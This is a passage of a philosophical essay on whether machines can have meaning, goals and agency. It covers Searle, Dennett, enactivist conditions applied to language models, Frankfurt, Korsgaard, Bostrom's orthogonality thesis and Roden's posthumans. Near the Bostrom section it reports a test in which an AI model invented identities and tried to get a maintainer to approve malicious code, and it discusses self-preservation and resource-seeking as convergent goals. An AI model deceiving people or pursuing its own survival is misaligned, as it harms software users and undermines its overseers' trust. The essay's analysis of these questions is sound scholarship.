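The **robot reply** is an attempt at such an explanation. If we put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols will be connected with hamburgers and not just with other symbols. Searle replied that this concedes his main point, that a program is not enough. He also thought that the camera and arms would not help. Even if, unknown to him, some of the characters he received came from the robot's camera and some that he sent out moved its arms, he would still only be matching shapes.

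The concession is real, but many defenders of machine thought can accept it. The second point is less convincing. Externalists hold that a word can be connected with a thing without anyone knowing what the connection is, as Oscar's "water" was connected with H₂O before anyone knew what water was made of. The man's ignorance of the camera therefore does not show that the robot's symbols are about nothing. Jerry Fodor similarly objected that even if a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of causal link, other links may be the right kind.

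Finally, the **brain-simulator reply** is that a program would understand Chinese if it copied every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle answered by imagining that the man, instead of handling characters, opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes with one connection for each synapse. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together do. He argued that the program simulates the pattern of the firings but lacks their power to produce thoughts, just as a simulated rainstorm lacks the power to make anyone wet.

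Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in the same way. You would go on talking exactly as before, but if Searle is right, at some point you would stop meaning anything. Paul and Patricia Churchland added that our sense of what is absurd is a poor guide here. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room and sees no light might wrongly conclude that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low for the eye to detect.

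### What users lend to computers

Some critics objected that Chinese characters do have meanings, so the man is handling meaningful symbols whether he knows it or not. Searle replied that the characters have these meanings only for the people outside. When a computer adds two and two and prints "4", you take the "4" to stand for a number, but nothing in the computer does. The intentionality computers seem to have is, in his words, "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". He called the intentionality of minds intrinsic, and that of sentences and computers observer-relative.

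If all people died, a dog would still want its dinner, but on Searle's view the marks a computer kept printing would no longer be about anything.

In the 1990s Searle extended the claim from meaning to computation. He argued that the molecules in a wall move in some pattern that we could map onto the steps of a word processor, so whether something runs a program depends on how an observer interprets it. Ned Block and others answered that something runs a program only if it would also have done the right thing had someone pressed a different key. The wall fails that test, while a computer passes it without anyone interpreting it. This is a good answer about computation, but it doesn't show that the computer's states are about anything.

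By 1992 Searle had also connected intentionality with consciousness. He held that the mind consists of conscious experience "right down to the ground", and that a state has intrinsic intentionality only if it is potentially conscious. This helps explain why he fully trusted the report of the man in the room. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the 1980 argument does not directly support the connection. One could accept everything that happens in the room and still hold that a program might understand language without being conscious, or that a robot might have a dog's consciousness and beliefs without understanding language.

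If understanding requires consciousness, and two beings could behave in exactly the same way while only one was conscious, then only that one would understand English. Their friends couldn't tell which one it was, and natural selection couldn't favor it over the other. Understanding would then be hard to study in people, let alone machines.

### Caring and grounding

John Haugeland, an American philosopher who wrote widely on AI, made a different complaint in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), that computers don't give a damn. We can follow a story about an insult or a betrayal because such things matter to us, and he argued that they can matter only to a being that cares who it is and how its life goes. A program may infer that the man in the restaurant left his hamburger, but a spoiled meal doesn't matter to it.

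Haugeland did not accept the Chinese room argument. He thought that Searle, as the person carrying out the program, was in no position to report on any mind the program might produce. In an interview with Eurozine, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he distinguished Searle's argument from his own observation that the language programs of the time had failed. Caring was still central to his view of the mind, and *Giving a Damn* (MIT Press, 2016), a collection of essays on his work, takes its title from this idea.

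One might object that a translator can understand a dishwasher manual without caring about dishwashers. Haugeland could reply that she cares about other things, such as getting the translation right, and that a being that cared about nothing would have no reason to prefer a correct translation to a wrong one. This reply has some force, makes no reference to being human, and allows that a machine might one day care. But it leaves open whether caring is a feeling or a way of organising one's behaviour. If it is a feeling, then whether a machine can understand depends again on whether it can be conscious.

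Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, put Searle's worry in a form that engineers could work on. He asked how a system's symbols could have a meaning that belongs to the system itself and is not "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the learner never gets from the characters to anything else.

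Harnad's proposed solution starts below the level of symbols. A system first needs copies of what its senses receive, which let it compare one thing with another. It also needs detectors, innate or learned, that respond to the features common to all members of a category. The system can then name the categories it detects and build further meanings by combining names. If it can detect horses and stripes, it can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first one it meets. Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn the detectors.

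Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that Harnad directed the grounding problem only at symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, whereas Searle meant his argument to apply to networks too. Harnad hoped that a hybrid of symbols and networks would solve the problem. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later revived it for language models with a story about an octopus, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents text as ungrounded.

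Harnad's solution also faces the problem of error that arose for the frog. A horse detector will also respond to a good model of a horse, and its connection with the world does not settle whether it stands only for horses.

### A vending machine goes to Panama

Dennett rejected the distinction Searle relied on. His *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) begins with a soft-drink machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state he calls Q. Certain worthless metal discs also put it into Q, and we call these cases mistakes, but nothing physical marks them as mistakes. The machine is a detector of quarters, rather than of both quarters and discs, only because its makers and owners want quarters.

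Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 were struck from the same stock as American quarters, and either coin puts an ordinary vending machine into the same physical state. But in Panama a quarter-balboa is the right coin and an American quarter is a kind of slug, so the state has a new meaning although nothing inside the machine has changed.

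Dennett, following Millikan on proper functions, says that exactly when the meaning changed depends on how the machine got there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one was already correct. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance meant nothing, and the state acquired its new meaning when somebody saw that the machine was useful. If the history is less clear than in these two cases, the question of when the meaning changed may have no answer.

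Searle and Fodor could agree with all this, because on their view the machine's states don't really mean anything. Dennett, unlike them, treated people the same way. Suppose Jones unknowingly goes to a Twin Earth where the animals that look like horses are another species, which Dennett calls schmorses. Jones sees one through a window. Believers in original intentionality think there must be a fact about whether he wrongly believes he sees a horse or rightly believes he sees a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thought there might be no such fact, just as there is none for the vending machine.

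### The robot and the sleeper

Anyone who thinks people are very unlike vending machines will find this outrageous, so Dennett offered a second thought experiment with a much more capable machine. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for more than four hundred years. You could install it in one well-chosen place, but someone might build a road there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and move away from danger.

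You will be asleep and unable to give orders, so the robot must make its own plans. It may meet other robots on similar missions and have to decide whether to compete or cooperate. It will need to monitor its own states and will be able to report on them. It will form new goals to help keep you alive, some of which may take a century to achieve. Another robot may even persuade it to give up its mission for a different one.

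Dennett argued that if no artefact can have more than derived intentionality, so that this robot only seems to plan and decide, then the same is true of us. He drew on Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. Like the robot, we exist because we helped something else survive, and we have come to pursue aims of our own that may conflict with its survival. This conditional argument shows only that being an artefact is no better a reason for denying thoughts to the robot than for denying them to us.

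Genes, however, cannot plan, and it would be odd if our thoughts got their meaning from things that have none. Dennett therefore traced our intentionality to natural selection. Selection represents nothing, but it favours features for some of their effects and not others, as it favoured hearts for pumping. He concluded that a remembered shopping list gets its meaning from something else just as much as a written one does, and that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does.

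The word "derived" has changed its meaning here. A paper shopping list is about eggs because the shopper had a thought about eggs. If natural selection represents nothing, it had no content to pass on to us. Selection may explain how we came to have thoughts with content, but we didn't borrow that content from it, just as a child who inherits the ability to speak isn't repeating what its parents said. Searle could accept this explanation of our intentionality and still call it intrinsic, since he always held that biology produces it.

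Searle allowed that a man-made machine could think if it had the right causal powers, and denied only that a program could supply them. He therefore did not hold the general view about artefacts from which Dennett's argument starts. That argument is more effective against people who think a machine's meaning must be second-hand because somebody made it.

Fred Dretske came close to that view, but made an exception for learning. He told Dennett that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was made, but could acquire it later. The robot's states might get functions of their own during its first years of experience. Dennett answered that if learning can do this within one life, natural selection can do it over the life of a species. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to, and there is a reason for this, though the chick doesn't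 know it. Dennett's answer seems right, but it supports original intentionality for Dretske's robot as much as for the cuckoo.

### Nanay's objection

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, Bence Nanay (2006) argues that Dennett misunderstood natural selection. Nanay points out that Dennett needs selection to explain why we have the traits we have, and that many philosophers of biology deny that it can. Elliott Sober, for example, argues that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two young, one with a useful new trait and one without, and the second dies. The survivor later has a daughter with the trait. The daughter has it because her mother got it by mutation and passed it on, and she would have it even if her uncle had lived.

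Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits that build up over many steps. Suppose a trait needs two mutations, the second of which occurs in one birth in a million. When hardly any animals carry the first mutation, the second will almost never occur in one of them. Once selection has spread the first to the whole population, the second has about a 63 per cent chance of occurring at least once in a million births. Even if the uncle's death does not explain why his niece has the trait, many such deaths help to explain why any animals have it, and that is enough for Dennett's argument.

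Nanay's other objection is that even if selection partly explains our intentionality, this would not make it derived. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it, but nobody would say that its colour is derived from his care with the coffee. With an artefact, the design is enough to explain the function. Because people designed corkscrews to open bottles, this corkscrew is for opening bottles. To say the same of a heart, we must say that selection favoured earlier *hearts* for pumping and that this organ is a heart too, and Nanay argues that we cannot sort organs into kinds in a way that helps Dennett:

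- If a heart is whatever has the function of pumping blood, we have assumed the function we wanted to explain.
- If a heart is whatever has a certain shape or structure, we leave out malformed hearts, and hearts differ greatly between fish and mammals.
- If organs are of one kind when copies of the same genes produced them, an eagle's wing belongs with the foreleg of an ancient amphibian.

One could restrict the last proposal to recent ancestors. Nanay replies that we would want to group an eagle's eye with the eye of its ancient amphibian ancestor, but not the eagle's wing with that ancestor's foreleg. The only difference, he argues, is that eyes have kept their function. What counts as "recent" would then depend on function, so the account would again be circular.

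But we can explain what an eagle's eye is for without the amphibian. If we look at the same stretch of the eagle's recent ancestry for both organs, we find that eyes helped those birds by letting them see and wings by letting them fly. The length of that stretch is vague, but this doesn't make the explanation circular. If the objection succeeded, it would count against Millikan's account of hearts as much as against Dennett's account of minds.

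To show that our intentionality comes from natural selection, Dennett needs the premise that Nanay attacks. He doesn't need it for the more important point of the robot story, which is that a purposeful maker does not by itself make a thing's thoughts second-hand. Suppose we discovered that engineers from another planet had designed the first human beings to guard something for them, and had then forgotten about it. We would be astonished, but we would not conclude that we had never really believed or wanted anything. Nanay stressed that his objection did not show that computers cannot think. He thought it more promising to argue directly that their intentionality is not derived, since some of them had acquired abilities that nobody had built in.

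### If all meaning is derived, or only some

Not everything with meaning can borrow it from something else that already has meaning, just as people cannot all live on borrowed money that nobody earned. If all intentionality is derived, it must be derived in the weaker sense that something without thoughts explains it. In that case, being made by people does not set a machine apart from us. Codex's states might be about a design tool in the same way as Choi's thoughts were, though it would not follow that they are. A person can still do far more than a vending machine, and a state can have a derived meaning without being a belief.

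If what people mean depends on functions, they may have no special authority about what they mean, and in hard cases there may be no fact about it. Dennett accepted both consequences. Many people will find them harder to accept than a thinking robot, which gives them a reason to hold that some intentionality is original.

If only some machine meaning is borrowed from people, we need to know what makes the difference. On Searle's view, it is a causal power of the brain that machines don't get from their programs, and we can't tell which machines have it until someone identifies it. If consciousness makes the difference, we need a way to tell which machines are conscious. Haugeland would look for something that matters to the machine. Dretske's condition, learning, is the easiest to check because we know whether a machine has learned, and a trained language model at least arguably meets it.

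Even a machine with original intentionality would have some states whose intentionality is only derived, like that of our written notes. If Codex had thoughts of its own, the notes it left for itself would get their meaning from those thoughts and no longer from people.

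## Goals and values grounded in living or in acting, from the 1960s

A machine could have thoughts of its own and still pursue only goals that someone else chose for it. A theory of content therefore does not explain what makes a goal an agent's own, or what could make things go well or badly for the agent. Some philosophers and biologists look for the explanation in how living things keep themselves alive, and others in what acting involves.

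### Self-production

In 1953 Hans Jonas objected to cybernetics on the grounds that living things, unlike machines, have needs. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described, without mentioning needs or feelings, how living things keep going. They coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for a network of processes whose products keep the network running and form a boundary around it. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than the factory itself.

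Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives the example of a simple protocell, a forerunner of the living cell, in which three substances turn into one another:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste, and molecules of M form a membrane. Each round uses one A and one F and yields two As, so the cell can replace an A that has decayed and also gains material for its membrane. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane falls apart. If the membrane lets in food too fast, the cell bursts, and if too slowly, the cycle runs down. Barandiaran concludes that B *ought* to produce M at a certain rate, and that the cell's own organisation sets this rate.

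Maturana and Varela at first thought that purposes belonged to an observer's description of an organism, not to the organism itself. *Living systems* contrasts their approach with the enactive one, which explains minds by what organisms do in their surroundings. Varela helped found the enactive school, and in "Life after Kant" (2002) he and Andreas Weber argued that organisms really have purposes.

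Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that autopoiesis alone cannot support this claim. A system either keeps producing itself or does not, so a cell with enough food for a day and a cell with enough for a minute are equally autopoietic. The concept gives us no reason to say that the second cell is worse off. Di Paolo added adaptivity, a system's capacity to register that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and to change course before reaching them. A bacterium that turns back when sugar grows scarce has this capacity. A tornado also sustains itself for a while, but as Barandiaran notes, it can do nothing to survive when the weather changes.

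### The 2009 conditions for agency

In 2009, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a definition in *Defining Agency*. They started from the thought that an agent does something by itself according to certain goals or norms, and derived three conditions for agency: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry.

Individuality means that a system marks its own boundary. A table, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent's boundary depended on an observer in this way, each observer would need another observer, without end. A cell doesn't need an observer to mark its boundary, because the processes that belong to it are those that keep one another going.

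Normativity means that the system acts according to norms that come from its own organisation. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they are not actions, because they do not follow any norm of hers.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system controls its exchange with its surroundings. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten, but the cat is the one acting. It is hard to say exactly what such control is. Supplying the energy is not necessary, because a gliding bird acts while the wind carries it. Nor can we easily find it by measuring how much each side affects the other, since a person who dives from a cliff and a person who falls from it move in nearly the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore describe two coupled systems, with S as the state of the agent and E as the state of its surroundings:

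dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

So far the relation is symmetrical. But F and G also depend on background conditions, such as whether the diver's feet are on the rock, and an agent can sometimes change one of these conditions, p, through its own state:

Δp = H(S).

The diver uses her muscles to break contact with the rock, and gravity then pulls her down. The paper concedes that the person building the model often decides whether to treat something as a background condition or as an ordinary variable. The theory therefore still depends partly on an observer, which it was meant to avoid.

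The paper's standard example of an agent is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It makes its own membrane, sugar is good for it because of how its metabolism works, and it controls its swimming by changing how its flagella turn. It detects only whether a signal is rising or falling, and doesn't need to know where it is.

A thermostat arguably has some control over its exchange with the room, because it can warm the room by switching on the boiler. But somebody assembled it, and its parts do not keep one another in existence. Its norm is not its own either, since a householder chose 20 degrees and a cold room does the thermostat no harm.

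The bacterium may not qualify as an agent. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food, much as a frog snaps at pellets. Its receptors respond to certain molecules whether or not these help its metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose metabolism does affect its swimming, and they hold that a subsystem with a fixed norm of its own acts on the rest of the organism like an outside constraint. Taken strictly, this means that many movements of real bacteria are not actions. They leave open how to treat reflexes. One could answer that the receptors evolved because they usually led to food, but then the norm would come from history, as Millikan thought, and not from the bacterium's present organisation.

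Theories that ground goals in present organisation have one clear advantage over theories based on history, which is that they allow Swampman, the chance replica of Davidson, to have goals as soon as he exists, because he would already need air.

Self-maintenance does not explain everything living things do. A hunger striker risks her life for a cause. Barandiaran and colleagues can explain this because they do not think all norms come from metabolism. Habits and ways of life can also form self-sustaining networks, so the striker may be maintaining her identity as a campaigner while harming her body. This does not explain the behavior of a Pacific salmon, which swims upstream to spawn and then dies. Neither its body nor its habits survive, yet finding a place to spawn seems as much a goal for the salmon as finding food.

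If habits can support agency, an agent need not be alive. The 2009 paper accepts this, though it holds that life is sufficient for agency. David Roden later used a related idea, functional autonomy, to describe posthuman agents.

### Language models

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, applied the conditions to language models and concluded that they are not agents. Engineers produce and alter a model, and its own activity does neither. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text, the mathematical operations or the hardware, which runs the same way whatever it is calculating. The model also has no norms of its own, since nothing threatens it and its developers choose which error training reduces.

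Barandiaran and Almendros judged language models less severely on interactional asymmetry. A model only responds to a prompt, but each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so it partly shapes the conditions under which it continues. Memory and tools increase this control. They called the model a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks that have a purpose for people but has no purpose of its own. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, similarly object to treating language models as agents rather than as models.

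Some of the evidence for this verdict is now out of date. Barandiaran and Almendros observed that models could find errors in their answers when asked, but did not otherwise notice them. Models that reason at length before answering now often correct themselves unprompted. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that models wait for requests because engineers built them to, and that nothing prevents a machine from starting on its own. This is a good reply about initiative, but it does not address normativity, because a system can correct its own mistakes and still be following someone else's rules, as a clerk follows his firm's. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that language models depend on outside signals to tell whether they have succeeded. It finds reinforcement learning closer to what enactivists want, because evaluation is part of the system's continuing interaction with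 its surroundings, though engineers normally still decide what to reward.

The harder question is whether anything could be at stake for a machine. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes strong enactivists, who tie autonomy to metabolism, from "soft" ones, who accept artificial forms of self-maintenance. If the soft view is right, engineers can try to build what language models lack. *OpenLife* (2026) treats language-model agents as a kind of artificial life, and defines lifelike autonomy as acting in ways that help one continue to exist. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) counts an artefact as precarious if it regulates the conditions of its own continued organisation, integrity or capacity. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) applies the 2009 conditions to an agent on a public blockchain, but addresses normativity only through an economic precondition.

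Suppose an agent sells programs and uses the income to rent the computers it runs on. If it earns too little, it stops running. It therefore helps keep itself going, and can do so well or badly. Barandiaran excludes machines because they need people for their design and continued existence. But dependence on others cannot be enough to rule out agency, since a tapeworm needs a host and a newborn baby needs its parents. The fact that the agent's files would survive on a disk after it stopped running doesn't clearly rule it out either, since a bacterial spore can lie dormant for years and then revive.

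A better objection is that the agent does not make its own parts. It buys computing time as we buy food, but we turn the food into flesh. Strong enactivists can exclude the agent for this reason. That is harder for anyone who explains the hunger striker by her self-sustaining habits, because habits do not make nerve cells either. They only organise the cells that metabolism provides, as the agent's programs and earnings organise hardware that other people provide. Anyone who grounds goals in life must therefore either treat metabolism as essential, and lose the explanation of much that people do, or accept that some machines could have goals of their own.

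*A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that self-maintenance is not enough for full agency. A system may have goals in the sense that it restores the conditions it needs, but a full agent also changes what it does in anticipation of future events. Codex, which had to plan a tool that did not exist, seems to do better on anticipation than on self-maintenance, while a bacterium does better on self-maintenance. This is a reason to treat anticipation and self-maintenance as separate dimensions, an approach Leonard Dung had already proposed for agency in general.

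### The size of a goal

The developmental biologist Michael Levin is less interested in whether something is an agent than in how large its goals can be. "The Computational Boundary of a 'Self'" (2019) proposes comparing agents by the largest goal each can pursue, measured in space and time. A bacterium works to change the sugar concentration around it over the next few minutes. A dog may guard a garden for an afternoon, but it can't work toward something happening in another town next month. People can work for things that will happen only after they die. Levin calls this range a cognitive light cone, after the region of space and time that a signal from a given point could reach. The range depends on what an agent works to bring about, not on how far it can see, so it doesn't include the distant galaxies that a telescope detects but has no goals about.

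Levin came to this view from studying how bodies take shape. In 2012 he and his colleagues reported that tadpoles with badly misplaced eyes, jaws and nostrils often grew into frogs with largely normal faces, because the organs moved along unusual paths to roughly their usual places. Ernest Nagel had used a tadpole's development as an example of a process directed at an end. Levin goes further and ascribes the goal of building a face to the cells as a group, although no single cell could have it. He describes cancer as the reverse, in which cells lose contact with their neighbours and pursue only cell-sized goals.

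The measure applies to anything with goals, whatever it is made of. A thermostat's goal covers one room for a short time, and Codex's covered one repository for about a day. But we have to identify a goal before we can measure it, which was the difficulty Richard Taylor raised about torpedoes. The measure also does not depend on whose goal it is. A general who devises a plan for a whole continent and a reluctant soldier who carries it out may be working towards the same state of affairs.

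### Wanting to want

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt tried to explain how someone can act on a desire that is not fully his own. He described an addict who wants a drug but also wants to give it up, and who wants the desire to give it up to win. Frankfurt called this last desire, which is about the addict's own desires, a second-order desire. When the addict takes the drug anyway, he does so against his will. Another addict has the same craving but does not care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt called him a wanton, and held that animals and small children are wantons too. On this view, a person is distinguished by caring about what he wants, and Frankfurt allowed that a member of another species could be a person.

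This theory applied to persons, not to everything that acts. In a 1978 paper, Frankfurt contrasted a spider walking across the ground with one whose legs move in the same way because a boy pulls strings tied to them. Only the first spider makes the movement itself, though it presumably has no opinion about its desires.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire. If an addict can disown his craving, he can also disown his wish to be rid of it, and he could disown a third-order desire in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Velleman responded by proposing a motive that an agent cannot disown, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Michael Bratman appealed to long-standing policies about which of one's desires to treat as reasons, because such policies organize a person's life over time. Alfred Mele thought the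 search for such a motive was a mistake, because desires do not deliberate or decide and so cannot stand in for the agent. In his view, someone who gives in to a craving still acts, though in a defective way.

Mele seems right about this, so a machine without second-order desires might still act, although it would neither endorse nor reject its goals. A coding agent may have the goal of passing some tests and an instruction never to alter them. The instruction limits how the agent may pursue the goal, but that does not show that the agent wants to be moved by one rather than the other.

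Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, consider the worry that goals given by a designer are not the agent's own. They propose testing whether an agent keeps a commitment when doing so means giving something up and no current instruction requires it, and whether it revises the commitment in response to reasons. The revision test is more informative, because a compulsion can also persist despite great harm. Frankfurt thought that whether a desire is someone's own depends on whether they endorse it, not on where it came from. None of us chose the upbringing that first taught us what to care about, so this standard seems fair to apply to machines as well. However, it would let a designer make a goal the machine's own simply by building in a second-order desire to have it.

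### Korsgaard and the shmagent

Christine Korsgaard argued that acting at all commits a person to certain norms. In *Self-Constitution* (2009) she compared acting to building a house. A house is meant to shelter people, so a builder who leaves holes in the roof fails by a standard that belongs to house-building, which he cannot dismiss as somebody else's preference. Korsgaard thought action has such a standard too, because an action must come from the agent as a whole and not merely from something in her.

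Suppose that Eve always acts on her strongest craving, and that what she does on one occasion commits her to nothing on any other. Korsgaard argued that there would then be no difference between Eve and the series of cravings that move her. To be someone who decides between them, she must act on a principle that would also apply in similar cases. Korsgaard concluded that acting commits us to Kant's two main principles, which are to take the means to our ends and to act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow.

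An agent plausibly needs some principles, but it is harder to see why they must be moral ones. If Eve always did what was best for herself, she would be fully consistent. Korsgaard answered that reasons must be ones that others can share, but this is a further claim, and many philosophers reject it.

Like the biological account, hers holds that agents make themselves what they are by what they do. She thought that other animals also act, on principles that their instincts supply. The argument does not require an agent to be alive. A machine that could step back from its inclinations and ask whether to act on them would be subject to the same norms as we are, whatever its makers intended.

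David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) questions whether such norms could matter to someone who does not already accept them. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim Korsgaard thinks essential to action. If we tell it that its movements do not count as actions, it can reply that it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. Similarly, aiming at checkmate may be part of playing chess, but that gives someone who is content to push the pieces around no reason to aim at checkmate.

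Defenders of Korsgaard answer that we can give up chess but not agency. Anyone who asks "Why should I be an agent?" is already looking for a reason, which is something agents do. Enoch replied that being unable to stop an activity does not give us a reason to do it well. If we were forced to play chess forever, we might still see no point in winning.

Enoch seems right about this, but even if his critics are right instead, they show only that those of us who are already agents cannot opt out of agency. An engineer can still choose what to build, and she might build a machine that plans extremely well without assessing whether it has reason to carry out its plans. Korsgaard could say that such a machine does not act, but then it would break no norm of action, whatever it did.

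### Any goal with any intelligence

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. It implies that a very intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on an island or making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom included "more or less" because some combinations would not work. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a machine whose final goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

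By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A simple planner shows why this might be independent of goals. For each action *a* it works out

V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P is the probability of each outcome *o* and U is the value the planner places on it. Suppose it can run a press, which has a 90 per cent chance of making 100 paperclips, or sweep up 500 grams of dust. If U is the number of paperclips, pressing scores 90 and sweeping scores 0. If U is the number of grams removed, pressing scores 0 and sweeping scores 500. We can replace one U with the other without changing anything the planner knows.

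This makes Bostrom's thesis plausible for machines built this way. We cannot infer from this which goals a trained network will have, since such a network may not keep its goals in a separate, replaceable part. This limit does not count against the thesis, which is about what is possible, not what is likely.

A moral philosopher might object that a fully rational being would see that paperclips are not worth so much effort. Bostrom answered that he was writing about intelligence, not rationality in any richer sense. Even if Korsgaard were right about what acting commits us to, a system could still ignore those commitments and be very good at getting what it aimed at.

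The thesis therefore needs only a fairly thin notion of a goal. The machine must represent a state of affairs and use that representation to guide its planning. It need not be alive or endorse its goal, and it does not matter who gave it the goal. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports a definition from Christian List that is close to what Bostrom needs. List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on both. He applies this definition to firms and nation states as well as to people.

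Even a thin notion of a goal has some content. Something must make U a measure of paperclips rather than, say, of images that look like paperclips to a camera. The machine would behave very differently in the two cases once it learned to draw, so the thesis relies on some theory of content that it does not supply.

Bostrom also argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. Fourie sees anecdotal evidence of such intermediate goals in a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several identities and tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Survival is only a means for Bostrom's paperclip maker, which would protect itself to make paperclips but melt itself down if that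 produced more of them. On the enactive view, survival is the end itself, and a bacterium seeks sugar in order to keep living.

An enactivist can therefore deny that the paperclip maker has any goal of its own without contradicting Bostrom, because they mean different things by "goal". We need Bostrom's notion to predict what the machine will do, but it gives us no reason to think that failure would be bad for the machine. Even if we say that a planner's wishes were frustrated when it scored 40 and might have scored 90, the planner need not be any worse off than a thermostat in a cold room.

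## Posthuman agents that people could not interpret, 2012 to 2018

David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, came to doubt that anyone can state what all agents need in order to have a goal, though the enactivists and Bostrom had both thought they could. Between 2012 and 2018 he argued that human technology might produce agents so unlike us that we could not make sense of them by ascribing beliefs and desires, and might not even recognise them as agents.

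### Agency spread across networks

The critical posthumanists had already questioned whether agency belongs mainly to human beings. Critical Posthumanism, an online reference work, traces much of their approach to the sociologist Bruno Latour, who used the word "actant" for anything that acts or that others treat as acting. Donna Haraway argued that what a scientist studies also acts and is not merely a resource. Karen Barad held that agents come into being through their relations rather than existing before them. Rosi Braidotti ascribed a self-organising force to life in general, and Jane Bennett extended a similar idea to storms and metals. For Bennett, agency belongs to shifting groups of people and things, and no member can control what the whole group does. On this view, the agent that built Choi's design tool was a group that included Choi, Codex, the repository and the power supply.

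Alf Hornborg and Andreas Malm make the main objection, which Crowley (2022) reports in *Accidental Agents*. They think these theorists confuse acting for a purpose with merely having effects. A meteorite greatly affects whatever it hits, but it does not act. Crowley replies that Bennett and her ally William Connolly do distinguish people from simpler things, since Connolly reserves "complex agency" for humans. Crowley adds that they aim to help people act with a better sense of what else affects the outcome.

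This is a fair answer to the charge that they treat people and meteorites alike. But a scale of complexity does not explain what it is to have an aim. A storm is very complex, but we have no more reason to think it has an aim than to think a cooling cup of coffee has one.

### The wide human

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) wanted a definition of the posthuman that applied only to agents and did not depend on what those agents would be like. He began with the "wide human", the system that people form with their tools, languages, institutions and domestic animals. Cities and financial markets depend on people to run them, and people depend on the system too. For example, nobody is born able to multiply large numbers, and we can do it only because others have taught us numerals and methods.

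A wide descendant of humanity is anything produced by a technical process from a part of the wide human or from an earlier wide descendant. Such descendants could be altered people, robots, uploaded minds or something nobody has thought of. According to the disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if technical changes have led it to leave the wide human, or if it descends from something that left that way. Roden compares this to going feral. A pig that escapes into the woods has also left the wide human, but it is not posthuman, because no technical change enabled it to leave.

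Nick Bostrom had defined a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as cognition or healthy lifespan, far beyond what people can reach without new technology. Roden thought this too narrow, because posthumans might lose some of our capacities and gain others for which we have no concept. His example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a powerful collective whose members can no longer think for themselves. He also wanted to avoid defining posthumans by their lack of a human essence, such as rationality. On one account of species, two populations are distinct because they do not interbreed, whatever else they have in common. Roden similarly thought posthumans would be distinct because they had split off from humans. Beings who stopped thinking in anything like sentences might split off because they could no longer take part in our society.

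Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, writes both that a posthuman "now acts outside" the wide human and that becoming posthuman means acquiring the capacity for independent agency. These two versions of the thesis are not quite equivalent. Suppose a firm builds two identical robots that can find their own energy and make their own spare parts. One works in the firm's factory and the other escapes to a desert. Both have the capacity, but only the robot in the desert acts outside the wide human. If a posthuman must act outside it, being posthuman depends partly on location. Codex is not posthuman on either reading, since people build and power the computers it runs on.

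Roden does not count ruins and discarded mobile phones as posthuman, although technology produced them and they no longer serve anyone, because they are not agents. In his 2014 book *Posthuman Life*, he required only that an agent have some degree of functional autonomy, which is the ability to use one's surroundings to keep going while becoming useful to other things. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and learning a skill increases it. An agent in this sense need not speak, reason or answer to anyone. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews pointed out that it need not be a moral agent either, and thought Roden should have said more about the difference.

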